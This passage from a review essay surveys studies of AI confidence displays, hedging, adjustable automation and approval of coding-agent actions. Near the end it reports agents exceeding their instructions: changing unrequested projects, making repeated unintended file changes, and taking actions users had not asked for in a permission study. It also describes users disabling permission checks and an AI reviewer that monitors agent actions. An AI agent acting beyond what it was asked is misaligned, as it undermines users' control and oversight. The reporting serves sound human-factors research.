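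Rescaling a model's probabilities can bring them closer to its actual accuracy without making them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested how well GPT-4.1, a language model, could pick the puzzle piece a person described. The model's internal probabilities averaged 97 percent, but it picked the right piece only 53 percent of the time. Rescaling the probabilities against known answers cut the average gap between probability and accuracy from 44 points to 16. The AUROC, which measures how well the probabilities separate right picks from wrong ones, barely changed, going from 0.64 to 0.62.

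### Updated confidence in the cockpit

The most encouraging evidence for confidence displays comes from another experiment on aircraft icing. McGuirl and Sarter had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw continual updates of its confidence.

Pilots who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

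The reversals suggest why the display helped. A pilot who lowers the nose to recover from a wing stall soon feels whether the aircraft is recovering. If it isn't, and the aid's confidence is low, she has two reasons to suspect that the ice is on the tailplane instead. Many other decisions don't allow this kind of test. For example, a surgeon who operates on a mistaken recommendation can't undo the operation and try something else.

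Both groups had the aid, so the experiment can't show whether pilots with a confidence display do better than pilots with no aid. That comparison matters because, in the earlier experiment on status and command displays, pilots given wrong information did much worse than pilots given none.

### Better reliance without better decisions

In other experiments, people used the confidence display roughly as designers hoped but did not make better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Participants gave an answer and then chose whether to keep it or use the AI's. Half saw a message stating how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

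Participants who didn't see the AI's confidence used its answers about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Those who did see it used the AI's answers much more often when its confidence was above 80 percent. But final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups.

The researchers attribute this to people and the AI doing poorly on the same cases. When the AI was confident, participants mostly agreed with it already, so there were few disagreements that the display could help settle. When the AI was unsure, participants were no more accurate than it was. Overall, participants were right 65 percent of the time on their own and the AI was right 75 percent of the time, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence.

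Even a perfectly calibrated confidence display can lead a physician to do worse than if she had always followed the aid. Suppose she sees 100 cases with the varying aid, follows it when it displays 90 percent, and decides for herself when it displays 65. She gets 54 of the 60 high-confidence cases right. If she is right in 75 percent of the other 40, she adds 30 and finishes with 84, which beats the 80 she would get by always following the aid. But if those cases are hard for her too and she is right in only 60 percent of them, she adds 24 and finishes with 78.

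Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tried to give some participants an advantage by telling them a person's marital status and hiding it from the AI. This made no significant difference, but the AI was nearly as accurate without that fact, and each of the experiment's eight versions had only nine people. A physician who has examined the patient may have far more information that the aid lacks. The study also made participants wait ten seconds before they could submit an answer, whereas a deadline would limit how long they could take.

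People may also fail to use the information in the display. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people puzzles that asked for the missing part of a visual pattern. The AI answered about six in ten correctly. Twenty people who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer were right 60.5 percent of the time, not significantly more often than people who saw only its chosen answer.

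The researchers then calculated how often a simple rule would have been right. The rule accepts the AI's answer if the AI's top probability is far enough ahead of the next one, and otherwise keeps the participant's answer. It would have been right 69.5 percent of the time. It was no better than the participants at correcting the AI's mistakes (31 percent against their 37.5 percent). Its advantage came from following 95 percent of the AI's right answers, while participants followed only 76 percent. Participants were overruling correct answers even when the AI's top probability was well ahead. The researchers devised the rule afterwards and applied it to the same answers, so it might do less well with new people.

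In a companion experiment on logic questions from a law school admission test, showing people probabilities didn't help. They were right 47 percent of the time, compared with 48.5 percent for people who saw only the AI's answer. People who got a written explanation from the AI were right 72.5 percent of the time. Unlike a percentage, a written explanation gives readers steps they can check.

### Learning to read the numbers

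People can learn to correct for misleading confidence if they quickly find out whether the aid was right. In Li and Steyvers (2026), *Learning to Trust*, 200 people watched one-second animations of coloured dots. After each animation, they saw an AI's answer to which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right, then found out whether they had judged correctly. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only clue. The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each.

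| Pattern of confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula. If the AI displays confidence *c*, the person perceives a chance *v* that it is right, where

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

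Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly she responds to its displayed confidence. At the start, *b* averaged about 0.60 and *w* about 0.69, so a typical participant read a displayed confidence of 50 percent as about 65 percent, and 90 percent as about 89 percent.

After each trial, both values shift in proportion to the participant's error. Suppose the AI is wrong after displaying 90 percent confidence, and the participant adjusts by a tenth of her error each time. Her *b* falls to about 0.51 and her *w* to about 0.49, so she takes the next 90 percent to mean about 83 percent. If the AI is wrong after displaying 50 percent, only *b* changes, because the logarithm on the right is then zero. People therefore learn most about how far to trust the displayed confidence when the AI is wrong with high confidence.

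These were close to ideal conditions for learning. Participants got feedback within seconds, 50 times in a row, and the aid's confidence was so informative that a perfect user would have been right 97 percent of the time. An emergency physician may not learn whether the advice was right until days later, if at all.

Even so, 44 percent of the people in the reversed group failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15 percent in each of the other groups. Real AI systems sometimes produce reversed confidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how well six language models could judge a writer's age from a text. For three of them, higher confidence went with more mistakes, and for two others, confidence was unrelated to accuracy. A reviewer who checked only the low-confidence answers from the first three models would have checked the answers that were more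 likely to be right.

### Confidence in words

Many people now get advice from language models, which usually express doubt in words if they express it at all. These words strongly affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4 percent of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 84 percent when it began "I'm pretty confident it's". Such words are also imprecise. A writer might use "I'm pretty sure it's" and "I'm quite sure it's" to mean the same thing, but people relied on the first 52 percent of the time and the second 92 percent. They relied on the neutral "I would answer it's" 68 percent of the time, so people treat an answer that expresses no doubt much like a confident one.

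*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) found that five language models gave 75 percent of their wrong answers without a hedge. The models answered 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once with a key detail missing. They hedged wrong answers more often than right ones (25 percent against 11 percent), but hedging was only slightly better than chance at distinguishing the two (AUROC 0.56). When the missing detail forced a model to guess, it hedged wrong answers about as often as with the full question. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging, though designers of aids for hurried people might well give the same instruction.

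Adding more hedges is not enough by itself. According to Poelitz and colleagues, an experiment by Kim and others found that phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people accept fewer of an AI's answers without making their own answers more accurate. Poelitz and colleagues then tested whether better-placed hedges would help. Their 210 participants decided whether to accept an AI's moves after reading recorded exchanges in which a person told it which puzzle piece to place. One group could see the board, while the other four had to rely on the AI's message, which took a different form for each group.

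| AI's message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% |
| With an exact description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description, and hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| With the description, and hedges where the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |

Hedges that appeared only on wrong moves worked very well, but the researchers could place them only because they already knew which moves were wrong. A real system has to place hedges based on its own uncertainty. Hedges placed that way cut acceptance of wrong moves by 7 percentage points and of right moves by 18, compared with the description alone. For every 100 moves, people accepted roughly seven fewer right ones and four fewer wrong ones, even though only about 36 percent of the moves were right.

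The plain description did better. It cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and had almost no downside, because participants could compare the piece the AI had chosen with the piece the person had asked for. The equivalent in the trauma room would be to show which findings the aid had used, so that the physician could spot any that were out of date.

Language models may also provide the least information about uncertainty when it matters most. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a study by Jackson and others in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious.

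### Which advice to check when time is short

In principle, confidence displays are especially useful under a deadline, because they help people decide which advice to check. For example, the physician's ten-second check catches 60 percent of the aid's errors, each of which does 100 units of harm. Checking wrong advice therefore prevents 60 units of harm on average. If her patient is bleeding heavily, each second of delay does 1 unit of harm, so the check does 10. It is worth making only if the chance of an error is above 10 / 60, or about 17 percent.

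With the constant aid, every answer has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, so she checks all of them. Each check prevents 12 units of harm on average and causes 10, for a net benefit of 200 units over 100 patients. With the varying aid, she checks only the 40 answers with a confidence of 65 percent. Each of those checks prevents 21 units on average and causes 10, for a net benefit of 440 units. With the overconfident aid, the lowest confidence shown is 85 percent, which implies only a 15 percent chance of error, so she checks none of the answers and gets no net benefit.

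The calculation assumes that her checks work equally well on all cases. If she catches only a quarter of the errors in the hard ones, checking them prevents 8.75 units and is no longer worth the delay. The calculation also assumes that she reads the display correctly and instantly, which is hard to do in a hurry.

### Reading uncertainty in a hurry

Cheong and colleagues tested how well people read displays of uncertainty in three experiments with 180 participants, who made decisions about wildfire risk and earned more for good ones. The risk appeared either as text or in one of five map designs. When participants had time to think, the form of the display made little difference to how well they decided. Under time pressure, they did best with a map in a spectrum of colours, although other designs followed cartographers' principles more carefully. Text and simple boundary lines were among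 the worst.

If an emergency service had tested these maps without a deadline, it would have found little reason to prefer one over another and might have chosen the text.

Boundaries that show uncertainty can mislead people even without a deadline. *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure* (Korporaal and colleagues, 2020) describes research on the cone that American forecasters draw around a hurricane's predicted track. The cone covers only 66 percent of the likely tracks, but people tend to treat places just outside it as safe.

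A map's design can also make people more or less cautious, whatever the risk. Matzen, Howell and colleagues (2024) found in *Transparent Risks* that people chose to evacuate less often when a map used colour transparency to show wildfire risk, and that adding clear borders only partly removed the effect. In *Volcanic hazard map visualisation affects cognition and crisis decision-making*, 81 people living near a New Zealand volcano used maps of a hypothetical eruption. Maps with zones graded from low to high hazard could lead to more cautious decisions under pressure than maps that outlined each hazard separately. An emergency planner may want people to be more cautious, but that doesn't necessarily make them better at telling dangerous places from safe ones.

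Korporaal and colleagues asked participants to choose landing sites for a rescue helicopter on maps of mountainous terrain, with or without a time limit. On some maps, dots marked areas where the data were uncertain. Neither the dots nor the time limit changed how often participants chose a correct site. When two sites were equally correct, however, participants tended to avoid the uncertain one, even if the other was farther away. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this caution, which the researchers see as loss aversion, the tendency to give a possible loss more weight than an equal gain. In a real rescue, flying the extra distance might delay help by several minutes, but avoiding the uncertain site might also keep the helicopter from landing on a slope steeper than the map showed.

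The shortest decisions in this research took about three seconds. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) had American soldiers in virtual reality use camouflage patterns to judge whether an approaching soldier was a friend or an enemy. In some rounds, a bar or a row of ten dots showed the aid's estimate of how likely the target was to be an enemy. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the target came closer. The analysis covered 29 soldiers.

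There was little evidence that either display changed how many mistakes the soldiers made overall, but the displays changed which mistakes they made. Without an estimate, soldiers looking at clear camouflage were cautious about calling anyone an enemy, so their "enemy" judgements were wrong less often than their "friend" judgements. Gardony and colleagues attribute this to training meant to prevent friendly fire. When the target started far away and the soldiers had an estimate, that caution disappeared. With the row of dots, 33 percent of their "enemy" judgements about such targets were wrong, compared with 18 percent without it.

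Both figures are very uncertain, and a programming error delayed distant targets by about a second. Still, mistaking a friend for an enemy is the worst error a soldier can make in this task, and the overall error rate did not show the change.

In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies of trust in AI advice in risky situations. Only one deliberately exposed people to the AI's errors, and their reliance on the AI fell less than their stated trust in it. Fike and colleagues call for tests of confidence displays under realistic stress.

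### A new kind of emergency

An aid's confidence is calibrated on past cases, and an emergency may differ from them. Sometimes the types of patients are familiar but their proportions have changed. Suppose an aid gives an injured person a 30 percent chance of internal bleeding, which is right for an ordinary week. After a bombing, the odds of bleeding among the injured might be five times as high. The aid would still show 30 percent, but the correct figure would be 68 percent, because the odds would have risen from 3 to 7 to 15 to 7.

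The aid's figures are no longer calibrated here, but they still discriminate, meaning that patients with higher figures are more likely to be bleeding. A physician could therefore use the aid to decide whom to examine first. Someone who knew how much the odds had changed could also correct the figures.

An unfamiliar condition makes an aid's confidence figures even less reliable. Suppose an aid that identifies bleeding patients is right 90 percent of the time when it displays 90 percent confidence. Then a chemical leak causes the same fast pulse and low blood pressure in patients who aren't bleeding. If these patients make up half of the new arrivals with those signs, and the aid is wrong about all of them, it will be right only 45 percent of the time when it displays 90 percent. Correcting the figures can't fix the problem, because the aid's confidence doesn't distinguish the poisoned patients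 from the bleeding ones.

Option sets fail for the same reason, since the conformal method also relies on data from past patients. Suppose its lists contain the right diagnosis for 80 percent of ordinary patients. If half of the new patients have a poisoning that isn't among the aid's possible answers, the lists will contain the right diagnosis for only about 40 percent of the new patients. The lists also may not get longer, so the physician may not notice the problem. If the aid gives bleeding a high probability when the patient has been poisoned, the list may have only one entry, which usually indicates an easy case.

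Poelitz and colleagues observed this kind of confident mistake in the puzzle task. When they surrounded the right piece with similar ones, the models made many more errors, but their uncertainty barely rose. GPT-4.1 often moved most of its confidence from the right piece to a wrong one instead of spreading it over the similar pieces. But vague instructions made the models much less certain. An aid may therefore signal doubt when information is missing but show little when one condition closely resembles another.

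On harder cases, a model's confidence can also stop distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. In one analysis, GPT-4.1's estimate of its own confidence had an AUROC of 0.65 over all 554 moves. On the 228 harder moves that the researchers used in their experiment with people, the AUROC was 0.5, no better than chance, and calibration was also worse. This helps explain why hedges based on the model's own uncertainty worked so badly in that experiment.

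A model's confidence can still be useful on unfamiliar problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chances of settling open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and then attempted 87 of them. Its estimates predicted which ones it would settle with an AUROC of 0.71. But nobody could know the estimates were useful until the model had attempted the problems, and an emergency team can't wait for 87 outcomes before deciding whether to rely on an aid's confidence.

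### When the aid misstates its confidence

Some aids misstate their confidence even on familiar cases. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI systems on answering questions from evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average confidence of about 98 percent and was right about 82 percent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the plain version of the task but slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried in other material.

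In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied how an AI's misstated confidence affects people by asking 126 participants to identify American cities from photographs. The AI was right 70 percent of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60, 70 or 80 percent depending on the group. Participants answered, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer.

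Overreliance was 41 percent with the overconfident AI and 28 percent with the calibrated AI, whose confidence matched its accuracy. Underreliance was 83 percent with the underconfident AI and 73 percent with the calibrated one. Participants' accuracy rose from their first answer to their last by 11.9 percentage points with the calibrated AI, 7.2 with the overconfident AI and 6.5 with the underconfident AI. Only about a quarter of the people with the overconfident AI noticed that its confidence was too high. This group received no feedback on their answers. People in the dots experiment did receive feedback, and most of them learned to correct for the AI's overconfidence.

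One remedy is to warn people when an AI's confidence is miscalibrated. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told 126 new participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them feedback during ten practice photographs. This time, 74 percent of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and overreliance fell to 32 percent. But underreliance rose from 73 to 80 percent, and the gain in accuracy did not differ significantly from that in the first experiment. Participants had stopped trusting the AI's answers as well as its confidence, although the answers were just as accurate as before.

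In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) instead adjusted the displayed probabilities because of the finding that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. By the formula they used, a displayed 90 percent feels like about 79 percent, and a displayed 10 percent feels like about 17 percent. They therefore displayed more extreme numbers, so that people would perceive the true ones. In experiments on rain forecasts and loans, people's decisions matched these adjusted predictions more closely than they matched predictions that were only calibrated.

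Nizri and colleagues also cite work by Vodrahalli and others in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it should have. This can happen when people would otherwise reject too much good advice, as they did in the visual puzzles. But the adjustment suits the average person under the conditions of the test, so a physician who takes 90 percent literally, or who has learned from experience what the aid's numbers mean, will trust it too much. Li and colleagues warn that companies could use the same technique to manipulate people.

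The remaining option is to keep checking the aid's confidence numbers against outcomes wherever people use it. A new version may need a new check. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 language models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

Checking whether an aid's stated confidence is accurate takes more cases than an emergency supplies at first. Suppose an aid displays 90 percent confidence for each of the first 20 patients and is wrong about four of them. An aid that was right only 80 percent of the time would make four errors on average, but a perfectly calibrated aid would also make at least four about 13 percent of the time. The physicians would have to treat many more patients before they could tell whether to believe the display.

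## Letting people adjust how much the machine does

A hospital could have an aid do less until it knows whether to trust the aid's confidence. In the first months, the aid might only mark abnormal findings. Physicians could turn on its recommendations once they had seen how often these were right, and turn them off again after a chemical leak.

Adjustable autonomy means the machine's share of the work can change during use. The automation is adaptable if the person makes the change and adaptive if the machine does. For example, a decision aid is adaptable if a physician turns on its recommendations herself, and adaptive if it turns them on whenever five patients arrive at once.

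Both kinds aim to avoid permanently fixing how much the machine does. People are left unprepared for a failure if the machine always does most of the work, and overloaded at busy times if it always does little. In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, de Greef and Arciszewski describe the goal as keeping the person's workload within a suitable range. The machine takes over work when the person has too much and gives it back when the workload drops, because people with too little to do also lose track of the situation.

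### What triggers a change

De Greef and Arciszewski's example is the command centre of a warship, where every nearby ship or aircraft appears on a screen as a "track". The crew has to work out what each track is, whether it is hostile and whether to act against it. The proposed system has four settings. At the lowest, the crew can look up the computer's assessment. At the next, the computer also highlights where its assessment differs from the crew's. At the third, it acts by itself but alerts the crew, who can intervene. At the fourth, it takes over the task entirely.

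Something has to prompt a move from one setting to another, and every candidate has a weakness.

| Trigger | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own request | An officer hands some tracks to the computer | An overloaded person may neglect to ask |
| A critical event | An unidentified aircraft comes within a set distance | Takes no account of how the crew is coping |
| Falling performance | The officer reacts more slowly | Real work seldom offers a clear measure of success |
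| Bodily signals | Brain activity or heart rate changes | The body reacts late, and people can perform well while straining |
| A model of the person | The computer predicts workload from the number and kind of tracks | The model only approximates how people think |

De Greef and Arciszewski combine a performance measure with a workload model. They keep critical events as a separate safety net for officers who are not overloaded but have missed something. For example, if the crew has not responded to a hostile missile by the time it reaches a certain distance, the computer steps in, but only for that missile.

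### One shift of control, step by step

Suppose an officer identifies tracks by hand and takes 20 seconds over each. Normally two new tracks appear every minute, which gives her 40 seconds of work. If traffic rises to six tracks a minute, she gets 120 seconds of work every minute, and her backlog grows by three tracks a minute.

The operator first has to notice that she is falling behind, which is hard to do while concentrating on the tracks. Then she has to decide which tracks to hand over. Airliners on known routes are probably safe to hand over, but she may want to keep a fast aircraft that doesn't answer calls. The computer also needs any relevant information that only she has, such as a radio message that explains an airliner's odd course.

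If all this takes 30 seconds, three more tracks arrive and she identifies none. After that, the computer handles four of the six new tracks each minute, which saves her 80 seconds of work a minute. When traffic falls, she takes the work back and needs about 10 seconds per track to review what the computer decided.

If the busy period lasts three minutes, the computer identifies 12 tracks and saves her 240 seconds. Handing over and reviewing take her 30 + 120 = 150 seconds, so she saves 90 seconds overall. If the busy period lasts one minute, she saves 80 seconds and spends 70, so the net gain of 10 seconds is hardly worthwhile. She could save more time by skipping the review, but she would be working with identifications that nobody has checked.

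The warship design shortens the handover from person to computer. The computer assesses every track all the time, even those a person is handling, so it has nothing to catch up on when it takes over. The officer still has to catch up when the work comes back to her.

The person and the machine can also share the decision to shift control. In *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, Clamann (2003) had 40 novices do a simulated air traffic control task while watching a gauge. The computer timed changes in automation using their performance on the gauge, which indicated their workload. In one trial the computer imposed each change, and in the other it suggested the change and the person had to accept it. During the automated periods, people controlled traffic better when the computer had only suggested the change. Clamann had expected the extra step of accepting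 to do harm when the computer took over analysis or decisions, but found no evidence that it did.

### Calling a play

The officer spends much of her 30 seconds working out what to hand over, and she could do most of that beforehand. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, base their method on a sports team's playbook. A team captain calls a play that the team already knows instead of directing every movement. The play sets a goal and limits what each player may do to reach it.

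For this to work with a machine, the person and the computer need to share a model that breaks the task into parts. A supervisor of uncrewed aircraft might call a play named "search the valley", which includes flying there, scanning the ground and reporting back. She could hand over the whole search, or choose the route herself and leave the rest to the computer. Miller and Parasuraman built a prototype for planning such missions and argued that it would keep the supervisor's workload manageable.

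In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested plays in a simulated game of capture the flag. People supervised up to eight robots by calling plays, steering the robots from point to point, or both. The flexible interface improved performance.

A play helps most in the situations its designers expected. When no play fits, the supervisor has to control the machine manually, perhaps with little recent practice, or call a play that fits poorly. Under a deadline, the poorly fitting play is tempting because it is ready to use, but calling it is a mistake much like accepting a wrong recommendation.

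### What people did with the controls

One experiment compared adaptable automation with two adaptive kinds under stress. After three hours of training, 36 operators ran a simulated, highly automated industrial process for four hours, in noise and in quiet. Some controlled the automation themselves (adaptable). For others, the automation shifted in response to either events in the process or changes in their performance (adaptive).

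None of the three arrangements gave a clear advantage in performance. Operators who controlled the automation themselves managed the process more actively and felt more confident. Operators whose performance triggered changes in the automation reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the other two groups. Noise is stressful but doesn't shorten the time available, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about deadlines.

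People who can choose the level of automation mostly pick one and stay there. *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) pooled five experiments in which 154 operators could choose among up to six levels. About 95 percent used one level more than half of the time. Operators favoured the middle of the range, rarely switched, and usually made small changes when they did.

These operators may have had little reason to switch levels if one suited the whole session. But a designer can't assume that people who can lower the level of automation will do so when the machine becomes unreliable. The starting level may matter more than the range of levels available.

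The least encouraging result comes from Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. Students did three tasks at once that resembled a pilot's work: keeping a moving circle on a target with a joystick, balancing the fuel in two tanks, and watching an automatic system for failures. In one of the two experiments, they could press the space bar at any time to have the computer take over the joystick task for ten seconds.

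The researchers matched each of these students with another who got the same help from the computer, in ten-second breaks at the same moments, but had no say in the timing. The students who chose the timing did worse at balancing the fuel, with an average error score of 183, compared with 128 for the others. They also rated their workload higher, at 73 points on average compared with 61.

Bailey and colleagues conclude that deciding when to use automation is itself a task, because people have to monitor their own performance as well as the machine. Students who pressed the space bar more often did worse at the joystick task and reported more workload. Pressing may not have caused either result, since people who were struggling had more reason to press.

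In the other experiment, a computer used the students' brain activity to switch the joystick task. These students performed no better than students who got the same switches regardless of their own brain activity. They reported less workload than the space-bar group, and the journal version, *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (2006), adds that they were more aware of their instruments. The comparison with the space-bar group is weaker because the two groups came from different experiments.

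Adaptable automation looks better when compared with a fixed setting. Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, used a simulated chemical plant with some of the demands of a small nuclear reactor. People ran the plant by hand, chose among actions the computer proposed, delegated any of four main tasks to the computer, or let it run everything.

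During normal operation, people who could delegate tasks kept the plant in better order than those who chose among proposals. When something failed, they handled it no better and were no more aware of the plant's condition. Le Blanc and colleagues had hoped for performance close to that of full automation without its usual problems when things go wrong, and they write that adaptable automation "fulfills half" of that promise. In their earlier experiment, with 101 students, they found no difference between the two arrangements.

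Most of these experiments measured workload and performance, and few measured overreliance. The closest measure in the study by Bailey and colleagues is the share of automation failures that people caught. Students with the space bar caught 89 percent and their matched partners 82 percent. The difference was not significant, so control over one part of the automation did not clearly make people watch another part more closely. The failure rate did affect detection in the second experiment, where students caught 91 percent of failures when the system failed often and 80 percent when it seldom did.

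### Adjusting at the busiest moment

The main objection to adaptable automation is that adjusting it adds work when people have the least time for it. De Greef and Arciszewski expect an overloaded operator to neglect the adjustments, as some of the hurried missile planners studied by Boussemart and colleagues did.

The space-bar experiment supports the objection, because it separates the burden of deciding from the benefit of the help. But it probably exaggerates that burden. Each press gave only ten seconds of relief, so the students had to keep making the same decision, whereas a physician who turned on an aid for the rest of a shift would make it only once.

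One answer is for the naval officer to set a rule before her watch, such as having the computer take the airliners whenever more than five tracks are waiting. In her busy period, the rule would take effect within two minutes, without her having to notice or decide anything. She would still have to review the computer's work afterwards, and the rule would be only as good as her guess about what would happen during the watch.

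The evidence for such rules is weak. In the noise experiment, operators whose automation changed at set events performed about as well as those who changed it themselves, without the extra strain that performance-based changes caused. This suggests people can give up the decision about when to switch without doing worse, but it doesn't show that they gain anything.

People may also decline to commit themselves in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with AI agents, which can take actions such as sending email or deleting files. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

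Some participants set standing rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), they told the agent to go ahead, ask first or never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the working day. They saw 10.9 requests on average, compared with 18 for people who judged every action separately. But when Yan included the time spent setting the rules, their total time was not reliably lower.

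Participants who set rules also blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions than those who judged each action, by about 20 percentage points. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, 133 did so because the participant approved them at the time. The designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why rule-setters did worse. It does show that setting a rule in advance reduces a busy person's work only if they don't have to decide again later.

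### Handing work to AI agents

Software developers now choose every day whether to let a coding agent work alone or to supervise each step. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. The developers rated how much autonomy they gave the agent in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work).

Differences between developers accounted for 27.6 percent of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities for only 2.1 percent. Developers gave agents somewhat more freedom in testing than in planning. But 12 percent kept the agent under close supervision even in testing, and 13 percent let it plan independently. This fits the pooled experiments, in which operators mostly kept to a preferred level. Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may matter more than the stakes of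 the task, and note that many agents apply one setting to a whole session.

Developers who granted agents more autonomy used no more safeguards than the others, and they tended to look less closely at what the agents asked permission to do. Although 83 percent said agents reduced their workload, 63 percent found at least half of the listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding.

People often give a machine broader permission than they mean it to use. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) described giving an agent access to a whole workspace and asking it to change a single project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the developer did not want.

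Usage records, unlike surveys, don't depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined these records for Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for new users.

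Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users still supervise, but do so by watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but a count of interruptions can't show whether people stepped in at the right moments. In about a third of interruptions, people supplied missing information or corrections, and 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

A quiz tournament came closer to measuring whether people withdraw control at the right time. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) put 23 experienced players on nine teams, each with two AI teammates that could answer some questions on their own. A wrong answer could lose the team points and its chance at the question. Between questions, a team could mute an AI for the rest of the game. One team muted an AI immediately after it answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence; the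 correct answer was Christ.

Muting the AI helped eight of the nine teams, and those teams got 79 percent of the benefit that perfect foresight would have given them. But only 9 percent of mutings came at the best moment. Most (73 percent) came too late, often after the AI had lost points, and 18 percent came too early, by almost ten questions on average.

Late muting is a form of overreliance, since the team leaves a poor teammate free to act. Waiting may have been partly sensible here, because a team couldn't undo the muting and so had reason to gather more evidence first. These players also had the advantage, which many users of decision aids lack, of learning at once whether each answer was right and deciding whether to mute during a break in play.

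### Whether control comes back

A deadline can lead people to give the machine more control. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours left to deliver, "I'm not going to read anything." He would let the agent generate the code, test that it worked and ship it. Another said they often approved requests without much thought when rushed. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who felt more pressure to keep up with others were more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand, though the correlation was weak. All of this evidence is self-reported.

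Pressure can also keep people from changing how much the machine does, as it did with the missile planners who carried on by hand. A hurried person may do whatever takes the least thought, which means letting a coding agent continue or, in a manual task, continuing to work by hand. If so, the setting in place when the rush begins largely determines whether the person or the machine does the work.

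None of these studies followed people through a deadline to see whether they took back control afterwards. Settings that stay in place make this less likely, because someone who clicks "don't ask again" to meet a deadline may still be working under that choice weeks later. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point turned off its permission checks or told it to stop asking about system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

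People do take back control after they notice a mistake. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a developer described removing his agent's permission to write files because it had repeatedly made changes he did not intend. The quiz teams likewise muted an AI after bad answers. But people can't respond to errors they don't notice, and they notice fewer once they stop watching.

Designers can make control return to the person automatically. In the space-bar experiment, the joystick task went back to the student after ten seconds. Claude Code's newer default has a second AI system review each action, but Claude Code goes back to asking the user if that system blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A hospital could let a physician delegate more to the aid for an hour, after which it would return to its usual setting. The hour might run out during another emergency, so the aid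 would need to warn her beforehand and let her extend it.

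## Requiring approval before the machine acts

Claude Code uses an approval step when it goes back to asking its user about each action. Approval takes three main forms. Under consent, the machine does nothing until the person agrees. Under a veto, it announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless she objects in time. Under a block, it holds up the person's own action until she justifies it. For example, prescribing software might refuse an order for two drugs that interact until the doctor gives a reason. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, examined a Japanese hospital's version, in which doctors need a password to override an alert.

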